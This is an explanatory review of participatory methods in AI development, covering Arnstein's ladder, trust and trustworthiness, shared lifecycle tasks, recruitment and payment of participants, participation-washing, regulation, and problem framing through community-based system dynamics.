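# Participatory methods across the AI lifecycle and what they contribute to trustworthy AI

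## What participation and trustworthiness mean, and how they are said to connect

Participatory methods let people outside a development team help build, test and adopt an AI system. Magana Arango and Shilton's review of such projects, *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks* (2025), describes Project Sepsis, which built a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians checked how accurately a machine learning model identified known cases, developers used the clinicians' feedback to tune the model, and nurses helped design the interface.

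Supporters of participatory methods expect people who took part, and perhaps others who hear about it, to trust the system more. They also expect the system to be better, because the developers learn things that only clinicians and nurses knew. Either can happen without the other. For example, a hospital's nurses could come to trust a tool that misses half the cases, or everyone on the ward could distrust an excellent one.

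In AI, the word "participation" is applied to many activities, some of which are doubtful examples of it. When researchers built ImageNet, a collection of roughly 14 million pictures for training and testing image-recognition systems, they had more than 49,000 workers in 167 countries filter and check the pictures through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), a history and critique of participatory AI, discusses this work as a kind of participation, but puts the word in quotation marks. The workers had no say in what the collection was for or who could use it.

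A stricter definition counts an arrangement as participation only if people outside the development team can use it to influence a decision about the system. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) applies a test of this kind to an online atlas of 131 projects. The atlas includes a project only if public documents show a mechanism by which affected people or frontline staff can influence the choice of problem, the data, the model, the deployment or the oversight. Harvesting public data does not qualify, nor does user testing without such influence. The project must have decision points, meaning moments when a choice is still open and outside input can change it.

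### Where participatory design came from

Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the early 1970s, as employers brought computers into the workplace. Trade unions drove many of the early projects, often with researchers, to give workers some power over the change. Conventional design ignored what workers knew from doing the job but had never written down. The remedy was cooperative prototyping, in which designers and workers made rough versions of a system together and learned from each other.

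Birhane and colleagues place this work in a larger campaign for workplace democracy, which also covered wages and the division of tasks. One branch, the Collective Resource Approach, was at least as much about bargaining as design. It spread knowledge about new technology among workers so their unions could negotiate over it with employers.

Large American companies that made office technology took up participatory design in the 1970s and 80s because involving the eventual users improved the product and saved time and money. Users might benefit as customers, but the arrangement did not give them more power and was not meant to.

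Both motives occur in AI projects, sometimes in the same one, and they imply different standards of success. If nurses have a right to shape a tool that will direct their work, a project that ignores them has failed even when the tool is accurate. But a project that includes nurses because they notice errors can drop them once the errors stop.

Participation also has roots in colonial rule. In the 1920s, British colonial administrators ruled through local chiefs and customs, and used the chiefs' involvement to claim legitimacy. Birhane and colleagues cite this history to warn that participation can lend authority to decisions others have already made. Critics of AI companies call the modern version participation-washing, which means claiming credit for participation while giving participants no real influence.

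Early AI research was speculative and academic, and it largely missed the participatory movements that reached personal computing and software. Later, systems that learn from data created a demand for people to produce and clean that data. Problematic uses of AI in criminal justice, healthcare and hiring then led researchers, campaigners and regulators to press for fuller participation, in the hope of catching risks that adjusting an algorithm cannot remove. As of 2022, Birhane and colleagues found no agreed minimum standard for judging whether an exercise was participatory.

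### Arnstein's ladder

The usual scale for measuring participants' influence comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods, and had seen officials call almost anything "citizen participation". *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) sorts these practices into eight rungs by how much citizens determine the outcome.

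The bottom two rungs are manipulation and therapy, which Arnstein counts as non-participation. In manipulation, officials put people on advisory boards to engineer their support. In therapy, they gather public-housing tenants to improve their attitudes while a broken window goes unrepaired for three months. The next three rungs are forms of tokenism. Informing is mostly one-way, from officials to citizens. Consultation invites opinions but doesn't promise to use them. Placation gives a few citizens advisory seats, while officials keep the right to decide. Citizen power starts at the sixth rung, partnership, where citizens can negotiate and make trade-offs. The top two rungs are delegated power, where citizens hold most of the seats on the deciding body, and citizen control, where they manage the programme outright.

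The scale applies to AI fairly easily. A city that publishes a description of its benefits algorithm is informing. If it collects comments, it is consulting, and if it puts two claimants on a ten-person advisory committee, it has reached placation. If claimants held most of the votes on whether to use the algorithm, that would be delegated power.

Published counts disagree on how much influence AI projects give participants. The essay *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, on the OECD's AI policy site, cites a review of 80 initiatives in which the vast majority consulted communities on narrow details of implementation. Mushkani's atlas shows more influence, with 39 of its 131 projects community-led, 26 in co-design, 22 in participatory governance, and only 6 in public consultation. Much of the gap probably comes from which projects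 are counted. The atlas excludes projects without documented influence, which removes the lowest levels of participation, and it relies on public documentation, in which projects can overstate how much outsiders decided. Even so, only 3 of the 131 projects are labelled "co-governance".

Arnstein acknowledged the ladder's limits. She noted that the real world might have 150 rungs, and that officials and citizens are each divided into factions. Some practices can also belong on any rung, depending on their purpose. For example, a city can hire poor residents for their knowledge or to keep them quiet.

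The ladder has a further limit that matters more for AI. It measures who holds power, but not whether the outcome is good. In one of Arnstein's own examples, planners in Denver assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave credit and advice, and that their shops were often the only place nearby to cash a welfare cheque. Planners and residents agreed to set up credit institutions instead. This was consultation, the fourth rung, where citizens have no guarantee that anyone will act on their views, but it still stopped a bad plan.

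Consultation can also mislead even when everyone means well. Repeated surveys found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. According to Arnstein, the mothers did not know their options and assumed that a small request was more likely to be granted. If they had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. Most people have seen very few of the options in machine learning, so they cannot ask for the others.

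### Trust, and deserving it

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help to achieve their goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. Usage figures are therefore a poor measure of trust. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and a nurse may distrust an alarm but obey it because the hospital's rules require it.

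More trust is not always better. Lee and See judge trust by its calibration, meaning how closely it matches what the system can do. Trust does damage when it exceeds the system's capabilities (overtrust) or falls short of them (distrust). The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. So when a participation project reports that its participants came to trust the system more, someone has to check how well the system performs to know whether that is an improvement.

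As for where trust comes from, Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a later review also titled *Trust in automation*, went through 127 studies from 2002 to 2013 and sorted the influences into three layers:

- Dispositional trust is what a person brings along, and it varies with culture, age, gender and personality.
- Situational trust depends on the setting (the difficulty of the task, the apparent risk, the organisation) and on the person's state at the time, such as confidence, expertise or mood.
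- Learned trust comes from past experience, from what the person already knows, and from how the system performs.

Participation can hardly change anyone's personality, but it could plausibly change the other two layers. A nurse who has spent months working on a sepsis tool knows more about it and may feel more confident using it.

This research leaves out a group that matters to participatory AI: affected non-users, the people who are affected by a system's output but do not operate it, such as welfare applicants. Hoff and Bashir included only experiments in which people interacted with an automated system to achieve a goal, and the accidents Lee and See describe happened to pilots and sailors. Affected non-users are exposed to a system's mistakes but cannot take manual control. The three layers may also apply to them, but experiments on operators cannot show whether they do.

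Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system, and of those who run it, that make trust in it deserved. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a review of 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences, point out that researchers use the word both for a real attribute of the system and for people's perception of that attribute. The second use is a problem here because any project that improved people's opinion of a system would, by definition, make it more trustworthy.

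For the properties themselves, a common reference is the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, NIST lists seven characteristics. A trustworthy AI system is:

- valid and reliable: it does its intended job accurately, over time, and in conditions unlike those of its training
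- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected events, or fails gracefully
- accountable and transparent: people can find out about the system and about who made which decisions, and someone answers for the results
- explainable and interpretable: people can see how it reached an output and what the output means for their purpose
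- privacy-enhanced: it protects people's identity and their control over information about them
- fair, with harmful bias managed: it does not discriminate, and its makers have looked beyond balanced statistics to matters such as whether disabled people can use it

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics. The characteristics can also conflict. Protecting privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and a more accurate model may be harder to interpret. According to NIST, analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but not how to resolve it, because that depends on the relevant values in the setting.

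Engineers have no special authority on how much accuracy a patient should give up for privacy, and this is a better argument for participation than any appeal to inclusiveness. NIST partly supports this argument. It holds that wider input throughout a system's life, if properly resourced, can make evaluation more sensitive to context, and that a broad set of interested parties should inform the decision to deploy.

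The list may change because NIST is revising the framework. According to the web edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This instruction is an example of what Mehrotra and colleagues mean when they call trustworthiness a contested concept, shaped by those with the power to define it.

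### A map from tasks to trust

Magana Arango and Shilton aimed to connect participation with both trust and trustworthiness. They searched Google Scholar, Google and YouTube, in English and Spanish, for material from 2017 to 2024. They looked beyond academic papers because many participatory projects are not intended for academic publication. They included projects that involved people outside the core research team in developing, designing, evaluating, auditing or governing a system, and excluded purely theoretical work. They stopped searching when further results no longer added a new region, method, form of participation or theoretical outlook.

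The resulting collection has 95 projects, 52% of them from North America and Europe. The stopping rule produces variety, as intended, but it also makes the collection useless for estimating how common anything is. Workshops (14%) and interviews (12%) are the most common methods in the collection, but they may not be the most common outside it.

Of the 95 projects, 57 described their methods in enough detail for the authors to place them on the AI lifecycle, the sequence of steps from deciding what to build to deciding whether to use it. The authors took the steps from a machine learning textbook and added those that large language models require. They looked for shared tasks, which are steps of AI development that developers and participants carry out together. They found eight and described what participants could learn and what developers could gain from each.

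| Shared task | What participants learn | What developers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | Why developers picked this problem for automation | A problem that suits the setting and its values |
| Choosing data or indicators | Why developers picked these data or indicators | Choices that reflect knowledge of the context |
| Collecting and labelling data | What the data include, exclude or lack | The ability to spot bias and unacceptable uses of data |
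| Selecting and tuning the model | What the model optimises | A model that fits the context |
| Prompt engineering | How prompts affect outputs | Standard techniques for interacting with the system |
| Interface design | What the outputs do and do not represent | The displays that people need to interpret outputs |
| Auditing | How often outputs go wrong, and in what way | Feedback on unacceptable outputs |
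| Deciding on adoption | Risks, performance, and which of the organisation's norms the system affects | No entry |

An indicator is a measurable quantity that stands in for a system's real target, as past spending might stand in for medical need. Prompt engineering is wording instructions to a language model. Auditing includes red teaming, deliberately trying to make a system produce harmful or wrong outputs to find its weaknesses.

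Participants learn about the system, which bears on trust, and developers learn from participants, which bears on trustworthiness. Participants can learn about the system's risks, including what harm it can do, to whom, and how often or how badly. They can also learn about its performance, including what it optimises, how well it does its job, for whom, and where it fails. In Project Sepsis, a single exercise could inform both groups. Clinicians who ran through known cases could see which ones the model missed, and the developers heard about it and retuned the model.

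Knowledge of this sort can lower trust as well as raise it, although Magana Arango and Shilton write that it "bolsters trust". A clinician who discovers that a model misses one case in five should trust it less. Lee and See's account implies that the goal is better-calibrated trust, so participation should raise trust in good systems and lower it in bad ones. A participatory process that raised trust in every system would be grounds for suspicion.

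A project might also involve only thirty clinicians, while its tool goes on to assess many thousands of patients who learned nothing from the exercise. Magana Arango and Shilton concede that participation on its own is an expensive way to build trust, since what the participants gain may reach the wider population only indirectly. The public learns only that other people took part, which is much weaker evidence about a system than having tested it.

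According to the paper, red teaming can make a system more trustworthy if the developers are able to fix what participants find. The developers must also be willing to fix it. In the terms of Arnstein's ladder, a developer who merely consults participants can listen to a complaint and ship the product anyway, while one in a partnership has to negotiate. The Denver planners did not have to be compelled, because the residents' objection cost them little and they could see that it was right. Formal power for participants matters most when the problem they find is expensive to fix.

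On the developers' side of the map, Magana Arango and Shilton name values, functionality, safety and acceptability as good qualities. Functionality is close to validity and reliability on NIST's list, which also includes safety. The map touches on fairness through spotting bias, and on interpretability through interface design. It omits security and accountability, although outsiders with enough standing could presumably contribute to accountability.

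Acceptability is not on NIST's list. Researchers can measure accuracy in a laboratory without involving anyone else, but they can establish that a use of data is acceptable to the people concerned only by asking them. The case for participation is therefore strongest for acceptability. It is weaker for properties that experts could have tested alone, where participation is justified only if participants find what the experts missed.

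The rows of the map are best read as testable hypotheses. The authors inferred them by reading project descriptions, drawing on earlier research on trust, and reasoning about what each task could teach each side. They did not measure anyone's trust before and after taking part, or compare participatory systems with others. The map can also go well beyond existing practice. The row for prompt engineering has entries in both columns, even though the authors reported a gap in the literature when they looked for participatory work on how people interact with language models. They describe the relationship between participation and trustworthiness as "complex and unproven", and found very little earlier work on it.

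Some rows of the map also have few projects. Mushkani's atlas, which builds on the same 95 projects, finds participation most often in problem formulation (85 of 131 projects), governance (72) and evaluation (57). It is much rarer in model training (16) and model development (9). A project can count under several stages, and the atlas covers only projects documented online, mostly in English or German. Still, the pattern is a problem for the map, because Magana Arango and Shilton think that participation has new things to offer in tasks peculiar to AI, such as selecting and tuning models, where outsiders seldom appear.

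The eight tasks are one way of dividing up the work, and they stop at adoption. In *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) developed a different lifecycle through four workshops with twenty participants in Montréal. It has five phases, all shared with citizens, and the last is co-maintenance. This phase is worth adding because AI systems keep changing through new data and updates after launch, which is about when many participatory processes dissolve. They also report that most participatory efforts are brief or confined to a single phase. Someone who joins for one phase takes part in only one or two of the tasks in the table and has to trust others with the rest.

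## Deciding who takes part and what they can change

Suppose a city wants a model that ranks applications for housing support. Caseworkers will use it, its rankings will affect applicants, and taxpayers will fund it. Before the first workshop, project leaders must choose which of these people to involve, how to find them and what to pay them. They also choose which decisions to leave open and whether participants' answers will be advisory or binding, and a good facilitator can't do much to repair these choices later.

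### Which groups to involve

Operators are the obvious choice because they know the work, they are easy to reach, and a tool they refuse to use is worthless. But they don't bear the consequences of most errors. An applicant may know why a form that looks complete is misleading, or how a month's delay affects a family, without the caseworker ever hearing of it. Members of the public know less about any particular system, but they have a claim to be heard on whether a city should use such a system at all.

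Other people influence AI systems only indirectly, such as those whose online posts become training data. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers about this group. They argue that participation requires being informed, then consenting, then having some power over the outcome. Developers rarely have contact with the people whose posts they use, so the process tends to fail at the first step.

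Companies mostly involve users. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared official advice with commercial practice. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, surveyed 130 AI practitioners about a specific system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involving outsiders to shift decision-making power. Only 11% of the practitioners gave a similar reason, while 58% wanted to understand stakeholders' needs.

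Typical end-users took part in 58% of cases. Affected non-users were involved much less often. 32% of practitioners said their system affected such people, but only 11% involved them. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%, so at least six in seven practitioners whose systems affected the public did not involve it.

Kallina and colleagues also did not find that practitioners were significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. But 4% of 130 is about five people, and a test on so few could miss a large difference. The sample was also mostly male and European, and the invitation probably attracted people who already cared about involving stakeholders. If so, the industry as a whole involves stakeholders less than these figures suggest.

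### How to find them

Project leaders usually choose who takes part. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 research papers that used participatory methods to design AI systems, and interviewed 12 people who had worked on them. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80. One interviewee described this approach as "just talk to some of your friends". Only six projects built relationships with community groups and let those relationships guide the choice.

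Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, found much the same in a collection of 37 projects. Researchers usually started the recruitment and mostly chose people who would use the system or who labelled its data. Many projects left out details of how they found participants, which makes it hard to judge whom those people represent.

An open call for volunteers is cheap and brings in people who care about the subject, but it favours those with free time, a good internet connection and strong opinions. Online sessions and flexible hours help somewhat.

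In targeted recruitment, a project seeks out particular groups, often through organisations they already trust. This is the best way to reach affected non-users, who may be few and may have good reason to avoid officials. But it is slow, and some academics Delgado and colleagues interviewed said long relationships fit badly with short grants and pressure to publish. It also gives power to whoever picks the partner organisation, since a tenants' union and a landlord-funded charity will send different tenants.

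Random selection, as for a jury, makes it harder for organisers to pack the panel with allies. It suits questions that concern the whole public, such as whether a city should rank applicants by machine, but it can leave out small groups. If 2% of residents claim a certain benefit, a random panel of 40 has a 45% chance of including no claimants at all. Organisers can reserve places for claimants, but then they still have to decide which groups matter.

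### What a stand-in can know

When the people concerned are hard to reach, projects often use substitutes. Delgado and colleagues found teachers playing the part of children and actors playing patients. Other projects had user research specialists relay information between participants and engineers, or used a model trained on people's stated preferences to vote on their behalf. But one interviewee who built a system for allocating resources found that many participants had changed their priorities by the end of the exercise, so a model of their earlier answers would have been out of date almost at once.

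Kiva is an American non-profit whose website lets people lend money, usually $25 at a time, to borrowers in 79 countries. The site's loan recommendations affect which borrowers get seen. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) ran three workshops, each with two one-hour sessions, on how Kiva could tell whether its recommendations are fair. Nine Kiva employees from five departments took part. There were no lenders or borrowers, so the employees stood in for the outsiders they knew best.

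There were decent reasons to involve Kiva's employees rather than its lenders or borrowers. The employees will decide what to change, and they see how helping one group can hurt another. Lenders' details are private, and recruiting borrowers around the world raises problems of language, logistics and ethics.

Kiva's employees see patterns across thousands of loans, so they could tell the researchers things that no single borrower could. They knew that many lenders don't read long profiles, because Kiva had already had to shorten what its pages first display. They also knew that some loans come with training or insurance that the site could advertise better. One employee suspected that a clear photograph of a smiling face attracts money, which is unfair to borrowers without one. Another explained that Kiva needs to turn visitors into lenders so that more borrowers get funded, but can't do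 so without favouring some loans over others.

The employees were less able to say how outsiders experience the system. One participant mentioned lenders who had lost money without understanding the risk, and wasn't sure whether this was a question of fairness. The group struggled to say how Kiva might measure people's sense of fairness. They agreed that borrowers' dignity matters, but only borrowers can say whether they find their own profiles dignified.

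Stand-ins also have their own interests. Lender conversion, which means getting visitors to lend, was among the most popular fairness indicators in the workshops. Participants argued that more lending helps borrowers, and overall it probably does, but it also keeps Kiva running. A borrower whose loan rarely appears on the site might have chosen a different measure.

Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest reaching borrowers through local partners, or letting outsiders propose indicators remotely in their own time. Until someone does this, the workshops provide good evidence about trade-offs but poor evidence of what borrowers would accept.

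### What to pay

The Kiva employees received $20 each for workshops held during their working day. This is a reasonable token for someone on a salary, but a market trader who closes a stall to attend loses the day's takings and may also need childcare and an interpreter.

The basic argument for paying participants is that participation is work, and unpaid participation favours people who can afford to work for nothing. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which argues for giving residents enforceable rights over municipal AI, adds that many participatory projects depend on training, facilitation, translation and sustained pay. Budgeting only for gift cards therefore omits most of the cost.

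Too much pay can pressure poor people into tasks they would rather refuse, such as reading abusive material, and people paid by a developer may hesitate to criticise its product. Fixing the fee in advance and paying it whatever the participants conclude reduces this hesitation but does not remove it.

There is no agreed rate for paying participants, even among researchers who study participation. For interviews of about an hour, Kim and colleagues paid AI researchers $50 and Ajmani and colleagues paid their interviewees $25. These fees were for research interviews, not for helping to design a system, but the difference suggests how arbitrary the sums are.

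One-off fees also don't reward people for work that stays useful. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) proposes credits for people whose contributions keep producing value. For example, a resident might contribute a test that catches a planning tool leaving out wheelchair ramps. The resident would earn credit again if the test caught the same fault in a later version. Mushkani warns that such payments need rules because people could game them.

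### Which decisions are open, and when

All 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed let participants shape the user interface. Only 8 aimed to let them shape the system's scope and purpose, and only 8 took their input on the model itself, such as its features, its objective or the threshold for a decision. None let them reject AI as the solution, but this is partly a result of how the sample was built, since a project that had dropped AI would not have become a paper about designing AI. Only 18 projects involved the same participants more than once.

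Commercial practice looks similar. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, the most common ways of engaging outsiders were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which usually happen after someone has decided what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees described working out the objective with users or affected non-users. Nearly all said their own or a client's management imposed it. Three involved outsiders to check whether the objective was worth pursuing.

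The argument for starting early is that the objective matters most and is easiest to change before anyone has built anything. There is also a case for waiting. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people about participation in commercial AI labs, nine of them industry practitioners. One recalled asking members of the public about the benefits and harms of AI models in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company saw no useful result. Interviewees on product teams got clearer feedback because people had something definite to react to. Early sessions therefore need a concrete case to discuss. If sessions are held later, it must still be possible to change decisions already made.

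Mushkani's atlas of participatory projects, by contrast, seems to show that early involvement is normal.

| Sample | What qualified | Where people took part |
|---|---|---|
| 130 AI practitioners | Any involvement of stakeholders in a system they had worked on | Prototype testing 42%, usability testing 41% |
| 80 research papers | Use of participatory methods to design an AI system | Interface 80, scope and purpose 8, model 8 |
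| 131 projects in the atlas | Public evidence of a way to influence decisions | Problem formulation 85, evaluation 57, model training 16, model development 9 |

Most of the disagreement comes from the middle column. The atlas leaves out user testing that gives participants no influence, which is probably much of what the surveyed practitioners were describing. A project that asks people only about buttons and menus counts as participatory in the first two rows but may not in the third.

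The atlas and the survey also sample different kinds of projects. The atlas concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian projects. Communities started many of these, so they were necessarily present when the problem was framed. The survey covers commercial development, about which little is made public. According to Groves and colleagues, labs have little incentive to publish their participatory work, and some fear giving away intellectual property. Mushkani therefore warns against reading the atlas's counts as estimates of prevalence.

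The atlas shows where people have influence in projects that can document it, while the survey is a better guide to what an ordinary company does. Neither is a representative sample. In both the atlas and the research papers, outsiders rarely influence the model itself.

### Advice or authority

Groves and colleagues reproduce a simpler scale related to Arnstein's ladder, with five levels: informing, consulting, involving, collaborating and empowering. Participants make the decisions themselves only at the last level, for example through a citizen-led board.

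Asking participants for advice rather than decisions has advantages. Participants may not want responsibility for a system they see only briefly, and when they disagree, someone still has to decide. Sometimes participants can't legally make the decisions. An interviewee on a public-sector project told Delgado and colleagues that the children it affected had no legal capacity to do so.

Advice tends to have little effect when it is inconvenient. A practitioner told Kallina and colleagues about finding significant risks to a vulnerable group, and said that management's response was about bad press. An interviewee in *Going public* took participants' views back to the company and was told to "go back and get a different answer". The study found that participation in commercial labs gave participants no decision-making power.

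A compromise is to make input binding on a narrow matter. Mushkani proposes "capability vouchers", which would let authorised community representatives restrict or pause one function of a system inside an organisation that has adopted the scheme. For example, a disability group might suspend a planning tool's image generator until it passed an agreed test. The idea is attractive because the community wouldn't have to run the whole project. But the paper only checks that the record-keeping format is workable, and it derives its requirements from the documents of four urban projects. There is no evidence yet that an organisation would honour a voucher that cost it money.

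### Participation-washing and the replies to it

Critics who speak of participation-washing have two complaints. The first, described in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025), is that a show of inclusiveness hides cheap or free data labelling by people with no real influence over the system. The second is that companies use participants' approval to claim legitimacy. An interviewee told Groves and colleagues, with some bitterness, that the company talks to some Black people, they say the product is fine, and the company declares itself fair and responsible.

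Practitioners often reply that a little participation is better than none. One interviewee admitted that "participatory" sometimes meant two hours, but still thought this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues argue that weak participation can be worse than none if it exploits people, strengthens those who already dominate a community, or replaces a more serious process. They seem right, but the harm depends a great deal on what the organisers claim, so two hours of usability testing does little damage if everyone calls it that.

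The criticism can also discourage people from doing participatory work. Interviewees in the labs named the fear of exploiting people, and of participation-washing, among the obstacles. The practitioners who worry most about doing this work badly may therefore avoid it, leaving it to less scrupulous colleagues.

A more ambitious reply is to restore the politics of participation. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) calls for a return to the Scandinavian union projects, which treated workers as a group with a right to shape their tools rather than as individuals with preferences to collect. A union, unlike a focus group, can also refuse to cooperate. The paper accepts that no community process can realistically overcome the cost and scale of training the largest general-purpose models, and it concentrates on systems that people adapt from such models for a particular school,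 farm or factory.

The cheapest reply is to demand details. Mushkani sets out a minimum record for any claim of participation:

- the stage of the system's life at which people took part
- who they were, as groups or organisations
- which decision they influenced
- the mechanism that turned their input into that decision

A press release can be checked for the stage at which people took part, who they were, which decision they informed, and how their input could affect it. "We consulted the community on our hiring tool" identifies, at most, the participants, and only vaguely. The account of the Kiva workshops covers all four. During evaluation, employees from five departments gave input on which fairness indicators to put on a planned dashboard. Researchers passed the findings to Kiva, which could use whatever it found practical. These details make it clear that no outsider took part and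 that the input was advisory.

The record sets a minimum standard for documentation. A project that can't fill in all four lines has given no reason to believe its claim. Filling them in doesn't guarantee quality, because a project can do so honestly and still have consulted the wrong people about something trivial.

### What the law requires

Official bodies recommend participation much more often than they require it. Most of the guidance that Kallina and colleagues analysed is not binding, and NIST's framework is voluntary. Chapter 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted by the European Parliament in 2024, mentions the "promotion of stakeholders' participation" in design, but the chapter covers voluntary codes of conduct, so it encourages companies to involve people without requiring them to.

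A firmer rule would probably have some effect, because 28% of the surveyed practitioners involved stakeholders partly to meet legal requirements, and they ranked this as their second most important reason. Kallina and colleagues suggest building on the impact assessments that the AI Act and the EU's data protection law already require. An assessment at the start of a project could require a company to report how it agreed on the system's objective with the people the system would affect.

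A useful law on participation would have to name the groups that take part and the decisions they can change. If it required only "stakeholder involvement", companies could easily satisfy it with the usability tests they already run, and one person Groves and colleagues interviewed expected companies to look for ways around any regulation.

Public bodies can do this without waiting for legislation, because they buy many of these systems. *The urban right to AI* argues that participation in city projects should begin with commissioning and procurement, since people who arrive after the objectives and data are fixed can change little. In the housing example, the city's contract could require the supplier to involve applicants before choosing what the model predicts, and to pay them for taking part.

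## Framing the problem with the people affected

The city in the housing example started with a solution, a model that ranks applications. Its problem might be that caseworkers take four months to read a form, or that it has 300 flats for 5,000 households, a shortage that ranking can't fix. To frame the problem, the city has to decide whether AI is a sensible response, what a system should predict or produce, and what result would count as success.

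Later work often can't repair a mistake in how a problem is framed. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) discusses an algorithm widely used in American health-risk tools. It was meant to find patients with complex needs so that they could get extra care. Need is hard to measure, so the developers predicted spending instead, assuming that sicker patients had spent more. But Black Americans have had worse access to healthcare and so spend less on it, and the algorithm tended to rate them as low-risk however ill they were. Predicting spending more accurately would not have fixed this.

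Sometimes the right decision is not to build an AI system. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) includes an account from a developer at an American public agency where managers wanted a model to find fraud that nobody yet suspected. The developer realised that the model would produce more referrals than the agency could investigate.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and a model catches 90% of the frauds while wrongly flagging 5% of honest claims. It will flag 90 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones. Anyone with a rough idea of the fraud rate can do this calculation before a project starts. Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud detector for over two years before realising that more than 90% of the cases it flagged were false.

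### Structured deliberation

The Situate AI Guidebook is a set of questions and a procedure for deciding whether a public agency should go ahead with an AI proposal, and on what conditions. Kawakami and colleagues wrote it with 32 people, including agency leaders, developers, frontline workers and 11 community advocates.

The inputs are a proposal and 132 questions: 52 on goals and intended use, 38 on social and legal matters, 18 on data and modelling, and 24 on how the agency will run the tool. These are too many to discuss in an afternoon, so the guidebook recommends a shorter selection, which includes 19 on goals. One of the better questions is what new problems the tool would cause elsewhere if it improved its target outcome perfectly.

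The proposed procedure has four stages:

1. The agency appoints a facilitator, who picks the topics and decides who should attend.
2. The group discusses the questions. The facilitator notes disagreements and anything nobody can answer yet.
3. The facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, the follow-up tasks, and the main counter-arguments with replies. The group meets again as people complete the tasks.
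4. The agency publishes the report, holds public meetings, takes comments online and announces how it will respond.

The group doesn't have to agree. An early version required consensus, but participants called this impractical.

An agency can turn the follow-up tasks and counter-arguments into requirements. In the housing example, a caseworker might object that applicants with poor English often send incomplete forms and would be ranked lower as a result. The follow-up task would be to check 200 old files. If the caseworker is right, the city could require in the contract that the model not use the completeness of a form and that the supplier report results for these applicants separately.

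The guidebook's main weakness is that it involves affected people late. The first version is for agency staff, and the public comments only after staff have made a recommendation, although some of the advocates wanted to join the workshops. Even among staff, one frontline worker said, many would find it daunting to raise a hand in front of managers. The worker suggested that these colleagues meet separately first and bring their concerns in writing. The guidebook was published before it had been tested in practice, so it was not yet clear that it stops bad projects.

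The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), from the American research institute Data & Society, fills part of the gap. Under the toolkit, agency staff give each affected group a 90-minute introduction to AI, then hold a second session to discuss the proposed system for an hour. When the agency asks possible suppliers for information, it can use the results to include questions about residents' concerns that every supplier has to answer.

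### Drawing the causes

Discussion is a poor way to show how one effect leads to another over several years. To show this, Martin and colleagues propose community-based system dynamics, in which people who live with a problem diagram its causes and then simulate them.

Participants start by naming things that change and connecting them with arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means the two things move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. In the paper's lending example, payments raise a group's average credit score (plus) and defaults lower it (minus). A higher score leads to more loans, which lead to more borrowers.

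Next they look for loops. If the extra borrowers make more payments, the score rises again and lending grows, which is a reinforcing loop. If they default more, the score falls and lending shrinks, which is a balancing loop. A loop reinforces a change if it has an even number of minus signs and counteracts it if the number is odd.

The group then separates quantities that build up (stocks) from the rates that fill or drain them (flows). For borrowers, this gives:

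borrowers next year = borrowers now + new borrowers − those who finish paying − those who default

If there are 1,000 borrowers this year, and 200 join while 150 finish paying and 80 default, there will be 970 next year. A computer can repeat this calculation for every stock over many years. The group can then see whether its theory produces the pattern people remember, and what a proposed intervention might do.

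Drawing a diagram also exposes assumptions. In the lending diagram, people who default leave the system and have no further effect on it. Someone who has defaulted might point out that they then borrowed from relatives, who fell behind on their own loans. A developer who has never defaulted could easily miss this effect.

The output is a causal theory explicit enough to dispute, and it can rule out a prediction target. In the health case, a patient might have drawn an arrow from "access to care" to "spending", showing that spending depends on access as well as need. The requirement would then be to predict something other than spending, or to show that access doesn't differ between groups.

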